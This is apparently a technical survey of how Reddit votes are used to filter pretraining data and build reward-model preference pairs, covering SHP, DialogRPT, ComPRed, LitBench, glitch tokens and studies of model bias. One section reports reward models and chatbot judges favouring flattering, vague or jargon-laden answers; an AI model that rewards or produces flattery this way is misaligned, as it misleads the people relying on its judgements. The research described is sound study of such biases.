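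Suppose recipes make up 2% of the reference set and 1% of the web, while chemistry explanations make up 0.5% of the reference set and 0.05% of the web. Recipes are then twice as common in the reference set as on the web, and chemistry explanations are ten times as common. The classifier therefore scores chemistry higher, even though the reference set contains four times as many recipes. It favours the parts of the reference set that are least like the ordinary web. According to Nait Saada and colleagues, the filter helps mainly because it removes bad pages, and the part of the reference set that the filtered data does resemble happens to be similar to the benchmarks.

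When the reference set is chosen by Reddit votes, the classifier therefore exaggerates the voters' preferences that are rare elsewhere on the web and ignores those that are common. Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using these classifiers to discard the worst text from a large archive, and advise against using them to extract a tiny "golden" subset.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, go further and argue that with enough computation, it is best not to filter at all. They took a random 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. They then trained models of various sizes on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version, repeating the text many times until the results stopped improving. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on three other collections. Small models did better with filtered data,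 but for models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave lower loss than all five filtered versions, including the one made with the complete DCLM-Baseline process.

That process had left only 2.1% of the text, or about 14 million tokens, a size that would severely handicap any dataset. Mohri and colleagues therefore ran a further test with 100 million filtered tokens, and large models still did better on the unfiltered text. When they also added junk to the training data, random strings of letters barely harmed large models, and extra web pages with shuffled words even improved them.

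To estimate when this would matter for real training runs, they repeated the comparison with up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters, then extrapolated to the full 240 trillion tokens. They predict that unfiltered text will outperform filtered text at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. This projection extends to 24,000 times more data than they tested. It also compares raw text with RefinedWeb, a set of simple cleaning rules, so it doesn't estimate when the DataComp-LM classifier would stop being useful.

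Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether text or computation runs out first. In Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter comparison, a model trained on 138 billion tokens selected from 7.85 trillion. With 57 tokens available for each one needed, even a strict filter left enough text. Mohri and colleagues held the text fixed and let computation grow, so every page removed was a loss. A common rule of thumb calls for 20 training tokens per parameter, which makes DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens enough for a model with 190 billion parameters. Small and medium-sized models need far fewer, and for them the evidence favours filtering. For the largest models a looser filter looks better, though neither paper shows how loose it should be.

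### Checking a classifier before using it

The reference set has a large effect on the result, with a gap of 6.3 CORE points between the ELI5 mixture and OpenWebText2. A builder should therefore check it first, counting its documents by website and subreddit and looking for formatting that a classifier could use as a shortcut. Li and colleagues deleted the headings "See Also" and "References" from their Wikipedia examples because at least one of them appears in 90% of articles. The weights on "Edit:" and "ELI5" suggest that the Reddit examples needed similar treatment.

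If the examples were chosen by votes, it is also worth training a second classifier on random comments from the same threads and comparing the pages each classifier keeps. This comparison requires no language-model training. If both keep nearly the same pages, the votes contributed almost nothing, and the builder can focus on the choice of subreddit instead of the votes' biases.

Next, a builder should check what the filter removes by taking an unfiltered sample of pages from known sources, such as local newspapers from different regions, and calculating the share kept from each. Strict filters magnify small differences in scores between groups. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, but one group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. A cut-off that keeps 10% of the higher group's pages keeps 6.3% of the lower group's. A cut-off that keeps 90% of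 the higher group's pages keeps 85% of the lower group's.

People should also read pages near the threshold, because a small change in it would affect those pages first. A reasonable test is to mix 200 pages from just above the threshold with 200 from just below, hide the scores, and ask readers which pages they would keep. With these sample sizes, a difference of more than about 10 percentage points in the share kept is unlikely to be chance. If there is no difference, the exact threshold is arbitrary as far as readers can tell, and the builder might as well keep more text.

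Such readings can reveal mistakes, such as a filter that discards every recipe or poem, but they can't predict how well a model trained on the filtered data will perform. Li and colleagues had 16 AI researchers and students judge 499 web documents, then compared several filters against those judgments. A filter that prompted a language model to judge whether each page was useful agreed best with the human judgments, with an AUC of about 0.82, but it produced a worse model than several fastText classifiers with an AUC of about 0.73. Choosing between two thresholds therefore still requires training a small model on each version of the data.

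## Turning comment scores into preference pairs

A thread with 20 answers contains 190 possible pairs. The simplest rule, that the higher-scoring comment is better, would label nearly all of them, but many labels would mainly reflect who posted first. People who build preference data from Reddit therefore spend much of their effort deciding which pairs to discard.

### Earlier uses of comment votes

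Facebook AI Research made the ELI5 dataset from Reddit in 2019. It has 270,000 examples from three subreddits, with comments and scores but no preference labels. According to Stanford, comments and scores alone are not enough to infer a preference, because early comments have an advantage.

A year later, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) dealt with this problem in a Microsoft project, *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*. They wanted a chatbot to pick the most engaging of several possible replies, so they trained a set of models called DialogRPT to predict which of two Reddit replies had received more feedback. They measured feedback in three ways: net votes, the number of direct replies, and the length of the longest conversation that followed.

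They didn't use the raw numbers, because a dull comment in a busy thread can collect more votes than a good one in a quiet thread. Instead, they compared two replies only if:

- both answered the same post or comment
- users had posted them no more than an hour apart
- the gap in feedback exceeded a minimum, both in absolute numbers and in percentile rank

A reply with more downvotes than upvotes could be the worse half of a pair but never the better half.

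The paper reports 133 million pairs, but only 40.7 million of them compare votes. The rest compare numbers of replies, or real replies with random and machine-written ones. On test data from 2013, DialogRPT picked the reply with more votes 68.3% of the time. Choosing by length was right 53.1% of the time. Choosing the reply that was most predictable under an ordinary dialogue model was right 48.8% of the time, no better than guessing, so a model can be good at continuing conversations without being able to predict which replies people will upvote.

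Gao and colleagues also asked people which of two machine-written replies they would prefer to send or receive, using 1,000 pairs with five judges each. A weighted sum of the three feedback predictions agreed with the judges 62.9% of the time. Multiplying this sum by an estimate of how human each reply sounded raised agreement to 79.2%. The paper doesn't report how often the human-likeness estimate alone agreed with the judges, so it isn't clear how much the Reddit feedback contributed to the higher figure.

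*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Anthropic, 2021) describes preference model pretraining, an extra training stage in which a model learns from a large number of public comparisons, including vote-based ones from Reddit and Stack Exchange. The model then learns from a smaller set of comparisons that people made specifically for the purpose. Noisy labels matter less here because the second stage can correct some of what the model learned in the first. Anthropic did not publish its Reddit pairs.

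### How Stanford built its dataset

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) is public and contains 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits. Stanford describes the following procedure:

1. Choose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where posts ask a question or give an instruction, and where users value helpful answers with some objective basis. r/askscience qualifies, but r/AskAmericans does not.
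2. Take the 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time in each subreddit, because Reddit makes it very difficult to get more. Use Reddit's search to find the 25 posts most similar to each, for up to 7,500 different posts per subreddit.
3. Keep text posts from before 2023 that have a score of at least 10, have never been edited, and are not marked as adult content. Drop posts by moderators and deleted users.
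4. Collect at most 50 comments per post, and use only top-level ones with a score of at least 2. Drop comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who wrote the post.
5. Compare the remaining comments two at a time, and keep a pair if the later comment has the higher score.
6. Put 90% of posts in the training set and 5% each in the validation and test sets, so that no thread appears in more than one.

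The cap of 50 comments stops a few huge threads from dominating the data, but 50 comments still make 1,225 possible pairs. A single comment can appear in up to 49 of them.

The subreddits in SHP contribute very unequal numbers of pairs. Cooking and baking questions supply 98,014, a quarter of the total, and r/AskEngineers supplies another 62,888. r/AskHistorians, which expects answers to cite sources, supplies 3,541, or less than 1%. A reward model trained on all of SHP is therefore trained on far more judgements about cooking and baking than about history. The search method also favours threads that were very popular or resembled popular ones. These threads may attract many voters who aren't regular members of the subreddit and probably know less about the subject.

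The minimum score of 2 removes spam, but it also removes every answer that a community rejected, such as dangerous advice with 30 downvotes. A model can learn to rank acceptable answers from the dataset, but very little about what makes an answer unacceptable. Stanford advises against using SHP to reduce harm and warns that the preferred answer isn't necessarily the more factual one.

Stanford's rules exclude edited posts but don't mention edited comments. People sometimes edit a successful comment to thank readers for their votes, which would show in the text that the comment scored well. A reward model could then learn to favour thank-you notes. Dataset builders can avoid this by dropping edited comments or deleting text that follows "Edit:".

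Reading some of the pairs can also reveal missing context. In the example that Stanford prints, a user asks r/askculinary how to take raspberries apart "down to the individual seeds" and links to a picture. One answer suggests an enzyme that breaks down cellulose. The other explains that raspberry juice fades from fabric and hopes that "she" gets nice photos of the stains on her dress. The printed question doesn't mention a dress, so the second answer seems to depend on something elsewhere in the thread. A model that sees only the question and the two answers can't judge that answer fairly.

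### A mistake in the documentation

Stanford's documentation contradicts itself about the central rule. The introduction says that a comment is better if it came later than the other and still has a higher score. The "seconds_difference" field is consistent with this, since it records how long after the less preferred comment the preferred one appeared and is never negative. But the first selection rule says the opposite, that the preferred comment was written "no later than" the other.

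The mistake is almost certainly in the selection rule, which should say "no earlier than" instead of "no later than". The documentation for SHP-2, a larger version of the dataset, repeats the wording but includes a row that contradicts it. In that row, the comment labelled as better has a score of 5 and appeared 23,048 seconds (6.4 hours) after a comment with a score of 2. Later researchers who copied the method also read the rule as "no earlier than".

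Anyone who followed the written rule literally would collect only pairs in which the earlier comment won, and would build the early-comment advantage into every label. Users of SHP can compare the timestamps in their copy to check that the preferred comment in every row is at least as recent as the other.

### The later-comment rule on one thread

Suppose a thread has four comments, posted 0, 1, 3 and 8 hours after the question, with scores of 120, 45, 60 and 8. They make six pairs:

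| Earlier comment | Later comment | Which scored higher | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 hours, score 120 | 1 hour, score 45 | Earlier | No |
| 0 hours, score 120 | 3 hours, score 60 | Earlier | No |
| 0 hours, score 120 | 8 hours, score 8 | Earlier | No |
| 1 hour, score 45 | 3 hours, score 60 | Later | Yes |
| 1 hour, score 45 | 8 hours, score 8 | Earlier | No |
| 3 hours, score 60 | 8 hours, score 8 | Earlier | No |

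Only one pair survives, with the comment that scored 60 labelled as better than the one that scored 45. Its score ratio is 1.33, so the thread contributes no pairs if the builder also requires a ratio of at least 2.

The comment with 120 points doesn't appear in the data. Under this rule, the first comment in a thread can only be the worse one in a pair, because no comment came before it, and the highest-scoring comment can only be the better one. A comment that is both first and highest therefore has no valid partner. Since early comments tend to score highest, the dataset probably loses the answer voters liked most in many threads.

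### What the rule corrects and what it leaves

The rule works because the later comment missed the thread's first visitors. If it still got more votes, the extra votes can't be due to being available for longer. But what matters is exposure, and availability is only one part of that. Because net votes are exposure multiplied by net approval,

ratio of approval = ratio of net votes / ratio of exposure

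with the later comment on top in each ratio. In the surviving pair, the comments have 59 and 44 net votes after subtracting each author's automatic vote, a ratio of 1.34. The label is therefore correct in terms of approval unless the later comment had more than 1.34 times as many viewers as the earlier one.

More people may have seen the later comment than the earlier one if a few quick upvotes moved it to the top of the page just before the thread became popular. If 2,000 people saw the later comment and 1,000 saw the earlier one, the later comment's net approval would be about 3%, against 4.4% for the earlier comment, which SHP labels as worse. A minimum score ratio provides a margin of safety. With a ratio of 2, the later comment would need about twice the earlier one's exposure before the label was wrong.

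The rule doesn't remove herding either. Stanford acknowledges that its labels may differ from what people would choose if they voted independently without seeing the score, and credits Stoddard with pointing this out. The rule also doesn't correct for voters' tastes. A joke posted three hours into a thread can outscore a careful answer posted at the start, and the rule will accept that pair.

The selection also makes the preferred comment the later one in every pair, except where the two have the same timestamp. Late commenters can read the existing answers and correct them, combine them or refer to them. A reward model might therefore learn to favour phrases such as "the other answers are missing", which make little sense when a chatbot gives the only answer. It is not known whether this happens with SHP, but a builder can reduce the risk by removing comments that mention other answers.

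### Training a reward model on the pairs

The usual way to train a reward model on these pairs is to minimize the Bradley-Terry loss, named after the statisticians who published the underlying model of paired comparisons in 1952:

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here r is the reward for a comment, and σ gives the modelled probability that the comment labelled as better is preferred. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69, using natural logarithms. If the better comment's reward is higher by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it is lower by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. DialogRPT uses the same loss in a different notation.

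Pairs that the model gets badly wrong have the most influence on training, and some of these will have the wrong label. If 30% of the labels for a certain kind of pair are wrong at random, the average loss is lowest when the rewards differ by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The model still ranks the better answer higher, but by a smaller margin than it would with correct labels. Random errors are therefore tolerable if there are enough pairs. A systematic error, such as a preference for jokes, is more serious because the model learns it more reliably with more data.

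Stanford trained two reward models called SteamSHP on SHP and Anthropic's helpfulness data. The larger model, with 3 billion parameters, chose the preferred answer in 72.8% of test pairs, and the smaller, with 780 million, did so in 72.0%. Nearly quadrupling the model's size raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, possibly because a large share of the remaining errors come from labels that no model could predict from the text.

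Stanford reports that a single model trained on all the subreddits had an accuracy of 65% to 80%, depending on the subreddit. Chance could explain some of this range. r/askcarguys has only 117 test pairs, so its measured accuracy could easily be off by 8 percentage points in either direction. Stanford also warns that a model trained on one subreddit, such as r/askculinary, does poorly on an unrelated one, such as r/askcarguys. Anyone who needs a reward model for medical or legal questions should therefore train and test it on those subjects.

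These accuracy figures leave out long examples. SHP contains inputs of up to 10,100 tokens, but Stanford found that training failed to converge on inputs of more than 512. It recommends shortening the question and skipping the pair if it is still too long. The excluded pairs probably include many of the most detailed answers, so a builder using a newer model that can train on longer inputs should include them and measure accuracy on them separately.

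### Score ratios and caps per post

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the label, so a comment that wins 60 to 45 counts the same as one that wins 600 to 45. Stanford suggests training only on pairs with a score ratio of at least 2, and using no more than five pairs from any post. In its experiment on r/askculinary, this improved accuracy on test pairs with ratios below 3.5 and did not reduce it on the rest. Removing pairs with close scores presumably helped because many of their labels were noise.

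The cap limits how often a comment appears, because a model trained on dozens of pairs with the same comment can memorize that it usually wins instead of learning why. Stanford recommends fewer passes through the data for the same reason, and notes that OpenAI trains reward models for only one pass.

The ratio between two comments' scores is less reliable when the scores are low. Suppose two equally popular comments receive four upvotes between them. Half the time, the upvotes split 3 to 1, and because each comment starts with a score of 1, the scores are 4 and 2, a ratio of 2. If the comments receive 298 upvotes between them, the probability of a split uneven enough to produce scores of 200 and 100 is less than one in a million. Both pairs pass the same ratio cutoff, but only the second is good evidence of a difference in popularity. Anyone building a dataset should therefore also set a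 minimum difference in points.

Rosset and colleagues used the size of the win without discarding so many pairs. They trained on questions from Stack Exchange that had at least one pair of answers in which the higher had 30% more upvotes than the lower. Within those questions, the better answer in a pair only needed more upvotes than the other. Their loss is

loss = max(0, m − (r_better − r_worse)), where m = log₁₀(votes for better / votes for worse)

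and it is zero once the better answer is ahead by at least m. An answer that wins 60 to 45 needs a lead of only 0.12, while one that wins 450 to 45 needs a lead of 1. Close contests still count, but they don't force the model to treat similar answers as very different. The method makes no correction for posting time, so a large win may partly reflect an early start.

### Comparing posts made close together

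DialogRPT's one-hour limit corrects for time differently from SHP. In the four-comment thread, it would allow only the pair posted at 0 and 1 hours, and would label the comment with 120 points as better than the one with 45 if the score gap was large enough. SHP discards that pair and keeps one that DialogRPT discards, so two reasonable corrections can yield completely different pairs from the same thread.

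The main advantage of the time limit is that it can use a thread's first and most popular answer. However, an hour is a long time at the start of a busy thread, and the first comment may have reached the top before the second arrives. *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (Hessel, Lee and Mimno, 2017) used much shorter gaps for image posts. In r/pics and r/aww, it paired posts made at most 30 seconds apart, with an average gap of 15 seconds. Quieter subreddits needed longer limits, up to two hours in r/FoodPorn. The paper also required the winner to have at least twice the loser's score and a lead of at least 20 points, so a win of 4 to 2 would not count.

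Hessel and colleagues considered dividing each post's score by the average for that hour, as earlier researchers had done. They rejected this because a single very popular post raises the average and so lowers the adjusted score of every other post from that hour. Expected scores can also change quickly. In r/aww, for example, the average was about 64 for posts made around 6 a.m. and 93 for those made around 7 a.m. Comparing posts in pairs avoids estimating an average.

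As a check, the researchers showed people 20 pairs of posts from each of six subreddits and asked which post in each pair had scored higher. People were right between 59.6% and 72.7% of the time, depending on the subreddit. Content therefore influences scores, but people often can't predict which post scored higher, even when the two were posted at nearly the same time. In one pair, 83% of people chose a photo of a cute rabbit that had scored 10 over a blurry photo of a duck that had scored 115. These posts were images with short captions, and answers to questions may be easier or harder to judge.

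Pairing only comments posted very close together would leave few pairs in most question threads. A compromise is to allow longer gaps as the thread ages, such as 5 minutes during the first hour and 30 minutes after that, and to check how often the earlier comment scores higher. If it does so much more than half the time, the allowed gap is probably too long.

### Naming the subreddit

A dataset pooled from several subreddits can contain contradictory labels because their users like different things. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park et al., 2024) addressed this by putting the subreddit's name in front of each question. Its dataset, ComPRed, has about 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits about science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. It uses SHP's later-comment rule, a minimum score ratio of 2 and at most five pairs per thread. It also excludes edited comments and pairs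 in which one comment has over five times as many sentences as the other.

They trained reward models with and without the name and measured how often each chose the comment with the higher score:

| Subject | Without the name | With the name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% |

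The gains are small. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the subreddit's name adds nothing when the question already makes clear which subreddit it came from, and a further analysis of their models' answers supports this.

The subreddit's name had a bigger effect on models that write answers. Kumar and colleagues trained these with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 predicted that answers from the model given the name would get more upvotes in 55% to 62% of cases, depending on the subject. Human judges preferred that model's answers 46.5% of the time and the other model's 37.1%, with the rest tied. Most of these judges were not regular users of the subreddits, so their choices reflect how well the answers fit an outsider's idea of the community.

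Including the subreddit's name takes almost no extra work, but someone who wants a general assistant must still choose which name to supply when the model is in use, and the wrong one makes answers worse. Answers written for a randomly chosen subreddit won only 41% to 48% of comparisons with answers written for the right one. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that closely follows a political subreddit's votes may repeat that subreddit's prejudices.

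### Adding answers that are clearly worse

In most threads, even low-scoring comments try to answer the question, so a reward model trained only on pairs from the same thread never learns that an excellent answer to a different question is useless. Rosset and colleagues therefore added "hard negatives", answers taken from similar but different questions. For each question, they found the ten most similar ones, left out any that were only rewordings, and ranked the borrowed answers below every answer to the original question. They picked borrowed answers with many upvotes more often, so that the model could not rely on poor writing or short length to identify them and had to learn whether an answer fitted the question.

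Training on these extra pairs made the model much better at finding the most upvoted answer among about 50 candidates. On r/ELI5 questions, its average score rose from 0.11 to 0.55 out of 1. But most of the candidates were answers to other questions, so the test mainly measured whether the model could tell which answers matched the question, which the extra pairs had taught it to do.

In a harder test, people compared machine-written answers to 500 difficult research questions. The model trained only on upvotes matched their preferences 38.3% of the time, worse than guessing. Adding hard negatives lowered this to 34.2%. Agreement rose above 50% only after Rosset and colleagues added pairs of answers written by ChatGPT, and it reached 66.8% with their full set of artificial pairs. Hard negatives help teach relevance, but they don't prepare a model trained on human forum posts to judge chatbot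 answers.

### Correcting for length in LitBench

SHP's rules don't control for length. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) applied the later-comment rule to r/WritingPrompts, where users write short stories in response to a prompt. It kept stories with at least 50 words, at most 2,048 tokens and at least 10 upvotes, and required the two stories in a pair to differ by at least 25% in upvotes. The preferred story was the longer one in 65% of the remaining pairs, so a reward model could have reached 65% accuracy by always choosing the longer story.

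To fix this, Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs by difference in length and removed some until the preferred story was shorter as often as it was longer, and by similar amounts. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 later pairs for testing. The method kept stories of many lengths and discarded far less data than requiring the two stories in a pair to be equally long would have.

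They then tested the effect of the filters by training 1-billion-parameter models on less filtered versions:

| Training data | Pairs | Accuracy on LitBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum upvotes and difference, no time rule | 395,000 | About 65% |
| Time rule and difference, no length balancing | 1.03 million | About 70% |
| All filters | 43,827 | Higher than both |

The second model strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. Training on the fully filtered data gave better results with about 4% as many pairs. A larger, 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data reached 78%, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose chatbot the researchers tried in 2025.

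This is good evidence for filtering, with two reservations. The first two versions differ in their minimum upvotes as well as in the time rule, so the gain from 65% to 70% may not be due to the time rule alone. The test set also went through the same filters as the final training set, which gives a model trained on that training set an advantage. For an independent check, Fein and colleagues had chatbots write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked people to compare the stories that the 8-billion-parameter reward model rated best and worst. People chose the story rated best 57% of the time and the one rated worst 41% of the time. This is a modest difference, given that the two stories were the extremes of 64.

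The filters also left the voters' tastes unchanged, as they should. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the preferred stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. That preference may be reasonable for fiction, but the same filters applied to r/legaladvice would keep a preference for humour there too.

Applied to the thread with scores of 120, 45, 60 and 8, the main selection rules give these results:

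| Rule | Pairs kept |
| --- | --- |
| Higher score is better | All six |
| Posted within an hour (DialogRPT) | 120 over 45, if the gap is large enough |
| Later comment has a higher score (SHP) | 60 over 45 |
| SHP's rule with a ratio of at least 2 (ComPRed) | None |
| SHP's rule with at least 10 upvotes and a 25% difference (LitBench, before length balancing) | 60 over 45 |

Reddit has so many threads that strict rules still leave enough pairs for training. Someone building a dataset from a small subreddit may have to accept weaker labels, and could keep more pairs but give the doubtful ones less weight in training.

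### SHP-2 and current reward models

Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* (2023) extends the original dataset to 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites. Its description lists 4.8 million pairs in total, but the Hugging Face viewer shows 3.97 million rows, so users should report the number they load.

Score ratios also need care in SHP-2, because it allows negative scores for Stack Exchange answers. If one answer scores 3 and the other −1, the ratio is −3, so a filter that requires a ratio of at least 2 would discard a pair with a clear winner. Some Reddit rows also have negative scores, although the documentation sets a minimum score of 2 for Reddit. Users should therefore reapply the dataset's filters and, where a score is zero or below, compare score differences instead of ratios.

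SteamSHP remains the best-documented reward model trained on SHP. *SHP dataset* (Ethayarajh, Duan and colleagues, 2024) lists SHP as test data for other researchers' Compositional Preference Models, which combine several separate judgements of an answer into one preference. It is unclear whether any current reward model is trained on SHP or SHP-2. As of September 2025, the SHP-2 files had not changed since January 2024.

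Reddit votes still contribute to new reward models through LitBench. *EnGRICH* (October 2026) uses LitBench's training pairs, along with other data, to train models that write out their judgements. It also tests them on LitBench's 2,480 test pairs, showing each pair in both orders so that a habit of choosing the first story can't raise the result.

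## Testing what carries over into models

Suppose a chatbot makes too many jokes and its developers blame Reddit's voters. They are making three claims at once: that high-scoring Reddit text contains more jokes than other Reddit text, that training on it made the model joke more, and that the votes caused this. A model that learned its jokes from Reddit may not have learned them from the votes, because many comments that nobody upvoted are jokes too. Each claim needs its own comparison:

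| Claim | Comparison that tests it |
| --- | --- |
| High-scoring text is skewed | High-scoring and other text from the same subreddit and time |
| Reddit text skews a model | The same model trained on Reddit text and on other text |
| The votes cause the skew | The same model trained on high-scoring Reddit text and on randomly chosen Reddit text |

Studies of what voters reward support the claim about the text, though most of the effects are modest. Far less research tests whether those preferences carry over into models.

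The claim about votes is easier to test for reward models than for pretraining. Votes supply the labels for reward models, so if training on those labels gives a model a new preference, that preference must come from the scores, including any effects of exposure and herding, or from the rule that selected the pairs. In pretraining, votes only decide which text is included, so their effect is hard to separate from the effects of everything else about the text.

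### Political leanings from partisan subreddits

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that Reddit text can change a model's opinions. The researchers continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2 on six collections of similar size, each containing left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral text from either Reddit or news sites. They used a classifier to remove text that might be hateful.

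They then gave each model the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that produces an economic score (left to right) and a social score (liberal to conservative), each between −10 and 10. RoBERTa fills in blanks instead of writing answers, so they left a blank where "agree" or "disagree" would go and compared the probabilities the model assigned to supportive and opposing words.

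Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most of the other shifts were small. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, compared with 0.64 and 0.61 for news. The 1.60 average is hard to reconcile with the six-point shift, which alone would bring the average across three Reddit collections to at least 2 unless leftward and rightward shifts partly cancelled out. Training for longer or on more text did not push the models to the extremes.

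The added text also affected performance on later tasks. Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation. The version previously trained on right-leaning Reddit text reached an accuracy of 86.0%, compared with 87.8% for the version trained on left-leaning Reddit text and 88.8% for the original model.

Because each version started from the same model, the added text very likely caused these differences. But the researchers varied the political leaning of the subreddits, not the scores of the posts, so the experiment supports only the claim about Reddit text. Testing the effect of votes would require comparing models trained on high-scoring posts with models trained on randomly chosen posts from the same partisan subreddits.

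Feng and colleagues also found that GPT models were generally more socially liberal than BERT models. They suggest that this may be because web text such as WebText and Common Crawl is more liberal than the older books used to train BERT. Of these two web sources, only WebText was filtered by votes, and the models differ in many other ways, so even if the explanation is right, it is little evidence about the effect of votes.

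### Usernames in GPT-2's vocabulary

GPT-2's vocabulary also contains traces of Reddit that are unrelated to votes. The model processes text as tokens from a fixed list of about 50,000, which OpenAI built by repeatedly joining characters that often occur together. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Watkins found that several strange tokens, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan", were the names of Reddit users. According to *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* (2023), these users belonged to r/counting, where people count upwards one post at a time.

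Models often failed to repeat these names. In *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, Willison reports that GPT-4 turned "davidjl" into "jndl" or "JDL". The token probably comes from the user davidjl123, who had made 163,477 posts in r/counting. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) describe such "glitch tokens" as vocabulary entries that are nearly or entirely absent from a model's training text. The model has had little chance to learn what they mean.

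Counts from OpenWebText fit this explanation. *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* describes a search of 20,610 files for every GPT-2 token, and many of the rarest were known glitch tokens. A related post, *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, lists "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan" with a count of zero. This evidence is indirect because OpenWebText overlaps only partly with GPT-2's training data.

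It is less certain how the names got into the vocabulary. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* guessed that OpenAI built the vocabulary from text that included Reddit comments, but filtered out comments like those in r/counting before training the model. *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* traces some of the names to the "Hall of Counters", a chart of the subreddit's most prolific members. Both accounts attribute the names' presence to how often they appeared, regardless of the posts' scores. Finding something from Reddit in a model therefore isn't evidence that it was included because of votes.

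### Popular and unpopular tweets

The most direct way to test how filtering pretraining data by votes affects a model would be to train matched models on Reddit text with different minimum scores, then compare their humour, tone and readiness to contradict people. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a study. The T5 paper tested Reddit-filtered pages but measured only benchmark performance.

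The closest experiment used Twitter. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, continued the pretraining of four models on one of two sets of tweets. The "junk" set had tweets of under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The control set had tweets of over 100 tokens with none. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens, and every model then received the same short training in following instructions. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

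| Measure | Original model | After long, unpopular tweets | After short, popular tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions, with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Understanding long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk on harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |
| Psychopathy (lower is better) | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

The psychopathy score, which comes from a personality questionnaire, rose by 73.5 points after training on popular tweets and by 37.5 points after training on the control set of unpopular ones. Without the control set, someone could easily have blamed popularity for the entire 73.5-point increase.

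The popular tweets were also much shorter, so the table can't separate the effect of popularity from that of length. Xing and colleagues report that popularity was a better indicator of the damage than length, and that short tweets and popular tweets contributed to different kinds of decline. This suggests that popularity may itself be a cause. But popularity isn't the same as approval, since angry replies count towards it and a tweet with no engagement may have had no readers. The researchers leave open whether other platforms would produce similar effects.

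### Reward models and counterfactual pairs

The evidence for reward models is stronger. SteamSHP's accuracy of 72.8% shows that a model can learn to predict which comment scored higher, but it doesn't show which features of the text the model relies on. LitBench identifies length as one such feature. Before its builders balanced the pairs for length, the labels favoured longer stories, and the model learned to favour them too.

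Comparing the answers a reward model scores highest and lowest can't fully identify such preferences, because the features of real answers occur together. For example, funny answers may also be shorter and better written. The solution is to use a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of the same answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. If the reward model consistently scores one version higher, that feature is probably the reason.

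Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this method to test five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite one answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other because rewriting also makes small, unrelated changes, which would otherwise affect only one side of the comparison.

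Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. The researchers calculated how often a model preferred the exaggerated version, which they call skew, and how often its choice differed from the human majority, which they call miscalibration. Guessing would give a miscalibration of about 50%.

On average, the four reward models tested preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People also liked lists, so the models disagreed with people in only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than guessing. The average disagreement rate across all five features was 39.4%. General-purpose chatbots acting as judges had a different weakness, choosing the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

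Part of the cause may be the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A small imbalance in the labels may become a stronger preference in the model, although the study did not retrain the models on balanced data to confirm this.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs designed to counteract each preference. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and added the feature to the rejected answer. After further training on these pairs, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and performance on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness (down 22.8 percentage points) and jargon (down 17.1). But disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to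 44.4% for flattery. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, though with only 100 questions per feature, chance may also have contributed.

These reward models were trained on Skywork, a collection of several preference datasets, so the results are not evidence about Reddit votes. But the method would work equally well on a model trained on SHP, and its side effects would probably carry over too. For example, a developer who adds jokes only to rejected answers may teach the model that jokes are always bad, even in subjects where people enjoy them.

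### Reddit Answers

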